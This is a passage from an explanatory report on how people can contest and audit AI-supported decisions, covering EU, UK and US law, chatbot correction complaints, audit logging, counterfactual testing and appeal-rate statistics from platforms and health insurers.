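Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, that person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. A lender might try to avoid this by having an employee sign off each score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score is itself a decision if the lender draws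 heavily on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, decided in February 2025, the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A bare formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be, which gives counterfactuals some legal standing as explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should also cover what-if access and information about predictive multiplicity, though this is their interpretation of the law and not a settled right.

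Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision that seriously affects them and was based on an AI system's output, even if a human also took part in it. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and people can then use the explanation in an appeal under other rules. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, but applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

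The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, has complicated this right. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. That is the Act's general start date, which the Omnibus left unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

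However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems before December 2027. Article 111 also exempts many older systems until their design changes significantly. The postponement also delays the Article 26 duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, so an applicant may have a right to an explanation before anyone has to tell her she could ask for one. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for an appeal, and the Omnibus doesn't amend it.

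The Digital Services Act lets users contest an online platform's moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform. These articles have applied since February 2024, with exceptions for small platforms. They don't give people a general right to appeal a chatbot's answer, because they only cover moderation.

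### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a signature alone shouldn't exempt it from these safeguards.

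The United States has no general right to appeal an AI-supported decision. People challenging a government decision can rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which often requires understandable notice and an opportunity to object. Lawfare and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* rely on policies that have since changed. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and the White House budget office replaced the memorandum that had implemented it in April 2025. The new memorandum still requires federal agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when high-impact AI harms someone.

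Rights against companies depend on the sector and the state. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person can dispute an entry in a credit file, and the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision, but neither law requires the lender to reconsider it.

Under Minnesota's consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, someone whom automated profiling has seriously affected can question the result, learn the reason for it, and find out what they could have done to get a different decision. They can also review the data and, if it was wrong, have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated. From January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will require companies to let people opt out of such decisions in some cases. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an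 appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result.

### Asking for a chatbot's false statement to be corrected

In a loan appeal, the error is usually hard to prove but simple to remedy. When a chatbot makes a false statement about a named person, a birth certificate may be enough to prove the error, but the company may be unable to correct its model.

In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy cases, complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned his name, but this would also have hidden accurate information about him. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which said in March 2025 that it was still handling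 the complaint.

That month noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he was convicted of murdering two of his sons, along with true details about his family and home town. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that adding web search had since made it more accurate. Newer answers no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model. It asked the regulator to order the data's removal and impose a fine.

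Neither of OpenAI's responses amounts to a retraction. Blocking a name withholds the false claim along with many true ones. When a newer version gives a better answer, nobody tells the people who read the old one that it was wrong, and Holmen could not know who they were.

Regulators have disagreed about whether such an error is in the model itself or only in its output. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can demand corrections only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious that December. It held that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities have to assess each case. If Hamburg is right, a company could comply by reliably correcting the output, without making the model unlearn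 the claim.

When Italy's regulator set conditions for ChatGPT's return to the country in April 2023, it required OpenAI to let people request the correction of false statements about them, or the erasure of their data if correction was technically impossible. A European Data Protection Board task force added in May 2024 that warning users about possible errors is useful but doesn't satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement. A workable remedy for someone in Holmen's position would be a correction that also holds when users rephrase the question. The company can test for this without knowing where in the model the false claim came from.

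## What auditors need in order to challenge an output

Auditors can compare many loan applicants' files, which an applicant who appeals can't do, but they seldom have her firsthand knowledge of facts such as her salary. They may work for the lender, for a firm it hires, for a regulator or independently, and they usually start from a sample of outputs or a pattern in complaints.

In the earlier example, a lender's software halves the income of people paid every two weeks. An auditor compares payslips with recorded incomes in 200 refused applications and finds the error in twelve, or 6%. If the lender has refused 10,000 people, about 600 of their files probably contain the error, though with a sample this small the number could be anywhere from roughly 350 to 1,000. The estimate doesn't show which other people are affected, but all twelve are paid every two weeks, so the auditor can ask the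 lender to check and rescore everyone on that schedule. Some will still fall below the threshold after their income is corrected.

The auditor needs the payslips, recorded incomes and pay schedules to do any of this, and the lender holds all three.

### Records for re-examining one output

To re-examine the purchasing memo, an auditor would need these records:

| Record | In the purchasing memo | What an auditor can check with it |
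|---|---|---|
| Input | The manager's request | Whether the memo answers the question |
| Context | Hidden instructions, earlier messages, stored memories | Whether something outside the request affected the answer |
| Retrieved sources | The price list as it read that day | Whether the list was wrong or the assistant misread it |
| Model version | The exact release | Whether other outputs from that release share the error |
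| Settings | Randomness, length limit, available tools | Whether a rerun uses the same conditions |
| Output | The memo as sent | What readers saw |
| Reviewer's action | Who approved the order, when, and after which checks | Whether anyone verified the price |

A link to a supplier's price list isn't enough for an auditor, because the supplier may replace the file. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends recording identifiers for datasets and for the process that produced the model, so that auditors can trace a problem back to the training data.

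*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes that logs also record when a person reviewed the work, how misunderstandings were resolved, and who made the final decision. In the memo example, a log entry with only the word "approved" doesn't show whether the purchasing officer phoned the supplier.

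### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with all these records, running the assistant again may produce a different memo. Language models usually choose words partly at random. With the randomness switched off, small numerical differences between computers can still change a close choice between two words, and that change affects the rest of the text. The provider may also have retired the model, or a search tool may return newer pages.

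The stored memo is therefore the evidence of what the assistant wrote, and reruns are better for testing why. An auditor should first repeat the unchanged input several times, for the same reason that Huang and Zhang used a matched control. If a hiring system scores the same CV anywhere from 0.57 to 0.63, and the threshold is 0.60, a score of 0.62 after a change of name doesn't show that the name affected the result.

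### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

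Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. The AI Omnibus postponed both duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

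These duties may not preserve enough information to re-examine one refusal. Article 12 is about monitoring the system, so a lender could arguably comply without storing everything in the table above. An auditor who notices a pattern after a year may find the oldest logs deleted. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 gives an outside auditor or an applicant a right to see the logs.

### Five ways a challenge can fail

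Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes *evidentiary rights*, which would let people verify the data used about them, compare their treatment with similar cases, and test whether different inputs change the result. The proposal starts from five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A lender rejects an application without a reason | An explanation |
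| Explanation without evidence | The reason is "insufficient credit history", and the applicant can't check it | Evidentiary rights |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform gives details of a removed post but accepts no appeals | A mandatory appeal route |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers decide however they like | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the file | Mandatory correction |

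Stewart thinks research and regulation have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four. To support this, he compares 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). In four cases, people had received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four challenges failed.

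Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case is more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. His coding adds to this problem because he recorded partial access in borderline cases if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which made stronger cases more likely to count as having evidence. He coded every case alone, and his tables give different totals, 11 and 13, for finished cases without access.

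Evidence also doesn't guarantee success. Six cases against online platforms failed even though Stewart rates access to evidence in those cases as full. He attributes this to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The statistics therefore only weakly support new rights, but the argument from fairness doesn't depend on them. An applicant can't show that her recorded income is wrong if she can't see it.

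### Letting people test the decision

Stewart's main mechanism is *counterfactual interrogation*, which resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. Within 30 days of a rejection, a person could ask to test up to 50 altered versions of their application. They would see each version's score, its confidence interval and its rank among applicants, but not the model's internals.

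The organisation would have to use the model version that made the decision and keep logs for three years. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in the applicant's favour. Any of four results would be grounds for appeal:

- a change that shouldn't matter reverses the decision;
- it moves the applicant by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves an applicant near the threshold by more than 5 points;
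- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, and a reviewer would judge its reasons.

The two sides may disagree about whether a change should matter. Replacing "25 years" with "extensive experience" could be a change of style or a loss of relevant detail, and Stewart leaves the reviewer to decide which. Results can also differ by chance. He reports informal tests in which results for inputs with the same meaning differed by 2 to 5 percentile points. The 15-point limit is well above that range, but the 5-point limit is at the top of it and would probably let in some appeals based on noise.

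Nobody has tried this scheme on real decisions. Stewart expects most people to need help from trained testers. Civil rights organisations provide such help under US fair housing law, testing landlords by submitting paired applications. His plan includes publicly funded testing services and a standard set of tests that would run on request.

### Auditing hiring decisions one at a time

An auditor with access to the scoring system can run a similar test on every applicant. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a method that needs two queries for each decision:

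1. The hiring system scores the candidate's real data, *x*, and selects or rejects them by comparing the score with a threshold.
2. The auditor replaces protected characteristics, such as sex, race and age group, with those of the favoured group. The qualifications stay the same, and the system scores this altered version, *x′*.
3. The auditor calculates the shift, Δ = *s(x)* − *s(x′)*, where *s* is the score. A negative shift means the candidate's protected characteristics lowered the score.
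4. The software flags the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the threshold.
5. A simpler model estimates how many points each characteristic contributed.
6. The software ranks the flagged decisions by the size of the shift, and people review them from the top.

Changing all the characteristics together detects the combined discrimination that Huang and Grote describe. But opposite effects can cancel out, so a small shift in the output doesn't prove that the system ignores these characteristics.

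Without access to a real hiring system, Barach trained a simple statistical model on US census records, treating an income above 50,000 dollars as "selected", and audited 14,653 of its decisions. Giving one rejected person the favoured group's characteristics raised their score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough for selection. The explanation attributed 21.5 points to sex, age and race, leaving almost half of the 38-point rise unexplained.

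The method flagged about 1,170 decisions (8.0%). About 130 of these (0.9% of all decisions) changed from rejection to selection, and the rest changed from selection to rejection. This is odd, because giving everyone the favoured group's characteristics should mostly raise scores. The baseline for at least one characteristic may not have worked as described.

Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the 130 rejections, while reviewing people by group membership found 6%. The size of the shift scored 0.963 at identifying flagged decisions and group membership scored 0.672, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A second dataset, on predicted reoffending, gave a perfect score, which Barach expected because only one characteristic varied.

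These figures don't show how well the method finds unfair decisions, because the two queries that produce the ranking also define the right answers. The queries already identify all 130 rejections, so an auditor could list them directly and find 100% of them by reviewing 0.9% of decisions. A better test would check whether people who examine the flagged cases agree that the rejections were wrong.

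Correcting every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach explains that education and working hours, which the method counts as merit, are correlated with sex and race. Unlike a group statistic, the method gives the auditor particular cases to reopen, but a short list of flagged cases doesn't mean the other decisions were fair.

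### Reporting flaws in general-purpose models

Outside researchers rarely have an operator's records, but they can test a public chatbot and report what they find. In this field, a *flaw* is any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. A general tendency to treat old price lists as current might count as a flaw, though one outdated price in a memo would hardly qualify.

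In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they need to know the model and version, how the reporter accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the reporter's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The team found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

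A person reporting a flaw through the FLARE-AI system first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even submitting evidence may be illegal. Other reporters fill in six required fields and can add more, such as steps to reproduce the flaw. The software turns this into a report that other programs can read. The reporter can download it or send it to several recipients at once, including developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies such as CERT, which handles software vulnerabilities.

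FLARE-AI is voluntary and can't make a developer reply, fix the flaw or correct earlier outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several participating organisations have committed to connecting their own systems. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws, but they leave its effect on the number of reports and the speed of repairs to future work.

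### What audit laws cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit reports selection rates for different groups, but as Stewart points out, an applicant can't use an overall disparity of 3% to contest her own rejection.

Illinois has gone further with companies that build the most powerful models. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it requires yearly third-party audits, unlike similar laws in California and New York. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the engrossed bill, an earlier version, the audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

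Under that text, auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. They check whether the company has followed the Act's rules for managing *catastrophic risks*, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

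The audit provisions don't give anyone the power to have an individual output corrected. The bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, such as those involving deaths, injuries or a model that deceives its developer, but a false statement about someone's criminal record wouldn't normally qualify. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

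### Secrets, privacy and cost

Operators can object that auditors would expose trade secrets. To address this, Illinois lets companies require auditors to read documents on site and forbid copying. Stewart would avoid most disclosure by letting people test a system's behaviour without seeing its code. He argues that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complex model, and would limit repeated tests across applications. For fraud detection, where testers might look for ways to evade the system, he would allow access only through licensed representatives.

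Operators could also cheat by recognising test queries and treating them differently, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for this kind of cheating.

Auditing is hard to reconcile with privacy because the records that make a decision easy to re-examine also contain a lot about the person, and Barach's method needs their sex, race and age. He would keep this information away from the hiring system and use it only for audits, but it could still leak. An operator could restrict access to full records and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed. A longer period would help auditors but increase the risk to privacy.

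Stewart notes that about 8 million of 200 million US credit users dispute an entry each year, at an estimated 5 to 10 dollars per dispute. He expects testing to add less than a tenth to the cost of deploying a system, but he is extrapolating from other procedures. Barach's method would need about 29,300 queries for his 14,653 decisions, which would cost little for a small scoring model.

Keeping old versions may cost more. A lender can store its own small scoring model for years, but it can't preserve a language model that another company hosts and later retires. Stewart proposes using contracts to pass the testing duties on to suppliers. A lender that can't get such terms should at least store the full input and output of every decision, so that a person can reconsider the case without rerunning the model.

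## How these mechanisms are measured in real use

A lender that keeps good records can also check whether its appeals procedure works. A high *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that change the original decision, doesn't mean the procedure corrects most errors. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loan decisions in a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If 100 people appeal and 80 win, the overturn rate is 80%. But even if all 80 winners had received wrong decisions, their appeals would have corrected only 8% of the lender's errors.

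The lender could measure its procedure in at least six ways:

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Share of people entitled to appeal who do so | Whether the others were content or didn't know they could |
| Time to resolution | Time from filing an appeal to the corrected outcome | People who gave up, and cases still open |
| Overturn rate | Share of appeals that change the decision | Errors nobody appealed |
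| Share of errors corrected | Wrong decisions put right, divided by all wrong decisions | Correct decisions that reviewers reversed |
| Recurrence | Share of corrected errors that turn up again in later decisions | Repeats that nobody traces to the same cause |
| Perceived fairness | How fair people think the procedure is, usually from a survey | Errors that people never learn about |

The lender can calculate the first three from its own files. The share of errors corrected is the most informative measure, but calculating it requires an estimate of the errors nobody reported.

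### What moves the overturn rate

If people appeal a share *u* of the wrong decisions, and reviewers reverse a share *w* of those, the share of errors corrected is *u* × *w*. In the example, that is 8% × 100%, or 8%. The overturn rate also depends on how many correct decisions people appeal and how many of those the reviewers reverse, so it can move in the opposite direction from the share of errors corrected. Each row below changes the example in one way.

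| What happens | Appeals counted | Against wrong decisions | Reversed | Overturn rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80% | 8% |
| An easier form brings in many more people | 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 40% | 80% |
| Another 300 people appeal correct decisions | 400 | 80 | 80 | 20% | 8% |
| Reviewers are lenient | 100 | 80 | 90 | 90% | 8% |
| Reviewers defer to the software | 100 | 80 | 30 | 30% | 3% |
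| The lender approves every appeal automatically | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100% | 8% |
| The lender fixes 60 obvious errors before counting them as appeals | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 8% |

The easier form gives applicants by far the best result, although it halves the overturn rate. A lender could lower its overturn rate either by making appeals easier or by telling its reviewers to reject more appeals.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. An applicant who forgot to attach a payslip may get the decision reversed by sending it later. This helps her, but it isn't evidence of a faulty model.

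### Appeals against online platforms

The largest official figures come from appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Given the volume, many of the original decisions probably involved AI, but the 30% isn't an error rate for AI because the Commission doesn't report how many were automated.

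In the first half of 2025, the Act's independent dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Eder, Russo and colleagues give higher rates in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, using the bodies' own reports for 2025. They work for User Rights, one of the bodies, and for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. At User Rights, the platform's decision failed in 84.4% of concluded cases. Default decisions account for part of this rate. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights needed the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% without enough information for a full review, nearly always in the user's favor. In cases that got a full legal review, the platform's decision failed 72.1% of the time.

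Another body, Appeals Centre Europe, saw the content in about 3,000 cases and sided with the user in 59% of them. It made more than 7,000 other decisions by default because it could not see the content. If all of those defaults also favoured the user, the combined rate would be about 88%. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, adds that the share of cases in which platforms send the content has stopped rising, and that they don't send it in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

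The rulings aren't binding, so a user can win and get nothing. User Rights also measures how often users get what they asked for, whether the platform gave way early or followed the ruling. The figure was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta's platforms. An overturn rate also leaves out users whose cases were turned away. User Rights declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside the law's scope.

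Eder and colleagues also describe an early stage when the platform sees the user's explanation and can reverse its decision before the body rules. Such reversals ended 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, but the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Two bodies that count these reversals differently could publish very different overturn rates for the same behaviour.

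### Appeals against US health insurers

Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members are now in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. These overturned denials numbered about 380,000, or 9% of all denials.

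KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This doesn't show that insurers became stricter, because the newer figure covers only the six largest insurers and excludes urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership instead of its number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente, for example, reversed only 40% of appeals in 2025. Its members appealed just 1.6% of its denials in 2024, so weighting by membership probably gives its low rate more influence than weighting by appeals would.

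Insurers published the 2025 figures under new disclosure rules that require percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports an overturn rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The overturn rate was lower in other US plans, at 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that failed appeals in Medicare Advantage go automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to review their own denials more carefully first.

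Rates also vary widely between services. The figures below are for 2024, but those for skilled nursing are from June only. They come from two investigations by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, one of which is *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). ASHE, an association for hospital engineers, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* report the results for the other two services.

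| Care after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

Insurers denied skilled nursing least often, but reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, the highest share for any service. Patients or providers appealed only 18% of the skilled nursing denials, so insurers reversed about 17% of them overall. The high reversal rate could mean that the first reviewers made many mistakes, that patients appealed only their strongest cases, or that the insurers gave way easily. For rehabilitation, some insurers reversed 14% of appealed denials and others as many as 86%.

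None of these statistics separates decisions that involved AI from the rest. The contractor naviHealth processed half of the skilled nursing requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. Pi and colleagues report that its owner, UnitedHealth, faces a class action over an algorithmic tool and maintains that the tool only advises human decision-makers. The reversal rate is a good reason to examine naviHealth's decisions, but it doesn't show that an algorithm caused the denials.

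### A random audit of denials

The HHS Office of Inspector General has also checked denials that nobody appealed. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), it drew a random sample from all the denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample had 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, and 430 of the 500 were eligible for review. Coding experts checked them against the coverage rules. Doctors reviewed the cases that depended on medical need, and a panel of three had to agree before a case counted as medically necessary.

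An estimated 13% of the prior authorisation denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, so the public programme would probably have approved them. Within three months, insurers had reversed roughly a quarter of these mistaken denials, or 3% of all prior authorisation denials. An estimated 18% of payment denials were mistaken in the same way, and insurers had reversed about a third of those, or 6% of all payment denials.

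In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong prior authorisation denial that someone appealed. In the formula, *w* was 100% and *u* was low, so wrong denials stood mainly because nobody appealed them.

More than 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2019, according to KFF. That success rate was about six times the share of denials that were wrong. KFF's figures imply that insurers reversed about 6% of all denials that year, twice the audit's 3%. The two sources cover different insurers and periods, but the gap is consistent with some appeals succeeding because of new documents.

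The audit covers only one week in 2019, its percentages are rounded estimates, and it doesn't show which decisions involved AI. Some denials that the watchdog counted against the insurers may have been permissible because the official guidance on insurers' own medical criteria was unclear.

The audit did find an error that an individual appeal would probably have left in place. One insurer's software should have sent certain claims to a person, but instead it picked the wrong tax number for the provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer noticed this only after the auditors asked for the file. It then paid the $108 claim and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. To measure recurrence, an auditor would return some months later and count how many new claims had failed for the same reason.

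### A language model that reviews appeals

AI can also help decide appeals. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for appeals by online sellers against restrictions on their accounts or products. After one human reviewer rejects an appeal, a second re-examines it, and the system is designed to predict the second reviewer's decision.

Second reviewers often reach a different result because they check more, for example by calling a supplier or comparing an invoice with a register. In the test cases, they made an average of 4.9 checks when they overturned a rejection and 2.0 when they upheld one. The system therefore records what evidence each reviewer checked, how they checked it, and what they concluded. For a new appeal, it finds similar past cases, identifies the checks that settled them, and looks for the evidence those checks require. If a critical piece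 is missing, it generates a request such as "please provide the supplier registration certificate" instead of guessing.

Second reviewers had overturned 19 of the 27 test cases. The complete system agreed with the reviewers 95.8% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a language model alone. These percentages correspond to 23 and 17 of 24 cases, but the scores of three other methods are consistent with a total of 27, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same cases. Approving every appeal would have matched the reviewers' decisions in 19 of 27 cases (70%), about as often as the language model alone.

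The company put the system into its live appeals process in January 2026. Over the first 136 cases, the system agreed with the second reviewer 132 times (97.1%) according to the detailed results, though the paper's abstract and conclusion give 96.3%. By the published rates, in three of the four disagreements the system asked for more information and the reviewer rejected the appeal. In the fourth, the system rejected a seller whom the reviewer reinstated. The system never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked.

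These results are encouraging, but they measure agreement with a person, who may be wrong. Agreement would also mean less if the reviewers had seen the system's answer before deciding. The second reviewers reinstated 48 of the 136 sellers (35%), half the rate in the test set, which shows how much an overturn rate can depend on the sample. Du and colleagues don't report whether sellers got decisions sooner. Their one detailed example, about an expired food product, took three appeal stages and 107 days.

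### How 43 public disputes ended

When people can't appeal, or an appeal fails, they may turn to courts, regulators or the press. Pi and colleagues found their 43 disputes by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition", then adding cases from research and the news. They screened 87 candidates and stopped when new ones no longer added to their categories. Because this method favours well-known disputes, the collection can show how contestation works but not how often it succeeds.

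The disputes ended in four ways: restitution for individuals, a change to the system, wider reform of policy or institutions, or little or no change. A copyright suit against Anthropic, for instance, led to compensation and changes in how the company handles training data. The US Take It Down Act followed a long campaign by survivors of deepfake harassment. Several European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

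The disputes over Britain's A-level grades, Stanford's distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, an eating-disorder charity's chatbot and the chatbot Lee-Luda all ended within a year. In each case, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt.

Time to resolution should be measured to the date a change takes effect, rather than the date a court orders it. In Idaho, people with disabilities challenged the formula that set their Medicaid care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula, but the state had still not fully introduced the replacement fourteen years after the dispute began.

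In a dispute over home-care hours in Arkansas, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm, which it eventually abandoned. Each exception would have counted as a success in an overturn rate.

### Designs that could show whether a mechanism works

Auditors can estimate how many errors an appeals procedure misses by checking a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. In the lender's case, they might check 300 of the 9,900 unappealed decisions and find 28 errors, which implies between about 600 and 1,250 errors among all 9,900. Appeals corrected another 80, so the lender corrected an estimated 6% to 12% of its errors. This range is imprecise but much closer to the truth than 80%.

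The audit doesn't show whether a particular change would help. To test that, the lender could use *staggered introduction*, for example by giving a new appeal form to 20 of its 40 branches, chosen by lottery, in January and to the other 20 in July. In the spring, auditors would sample decisions from both groups and count the uncorrected errors. A change in the economy would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison the way it could if every branch switched on the same day.

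The third design uses *seeded errors*, mistakes that the researchers plant and can therefore count. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, they have missed 60%. The lender should plant the errors in copies of old files so that no real applicant is harmed, and include correct decisions to see how many the reviewers reverse. The measured catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Using old files tests only the reviewers. To find out whether applicants notice errors, the lender would have to show them false information, which calls for consent and a prompt correction.

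The 2022 Medicare Advantage audit used the first design, though the decisions it reviewed may or may not have involved AI. Irons and colleagues seeded errors by making about 30% of the answers in their experiment wrong, but their participants were not handling real cases. The figures from the Commission, KFF, and Du and colleagues describe mechanisms already in use, with no comparison group that lacked them.

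In January 2026, the US government began testing prior authorisation with AI and other technologies for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. Researchers could compare these states with others, but a simple comparison could not separate the effect of the technology from that of the new approval requirement, because the programme introduces both together. They would also need random audits, because a state without prior authorisation has no denials to appeal.

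Surveys of perceived fairness should include people who lost their appeals and people who never appealed, because those who have just won will probably rate the procedure more highly than those who lost. In KFF's polling, nearly seven in ten insured adults call prior authorisation a burden, which measures inconvenience and doesn't show whether they think appeals are fair.

### Measuring the retraction of single claims

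The official statistics count whole decisions, while laboratory tests of retraction count single claims. Because researchers know which claims are false, they can directly calculate the share of errors that were corrected. In Prasad and colleagues' test, about two-thirds of the false claims stayed in the answer without a valid correction. StateGraph's test also scores each dependent claim. But these tests leave out what happens in real use, where people may forward a memo, miss a deadline or give up on an objection.

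Field data on disputes with chatbots are much scarcer. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 4% for the share of ChatGPT conversations that include any feedback. This is a rough measure of uptake, but it doesn't show whether the model withdrew a claim, whether the withdrawal was right, or what happened to other claims that depended on the withdrawn one.

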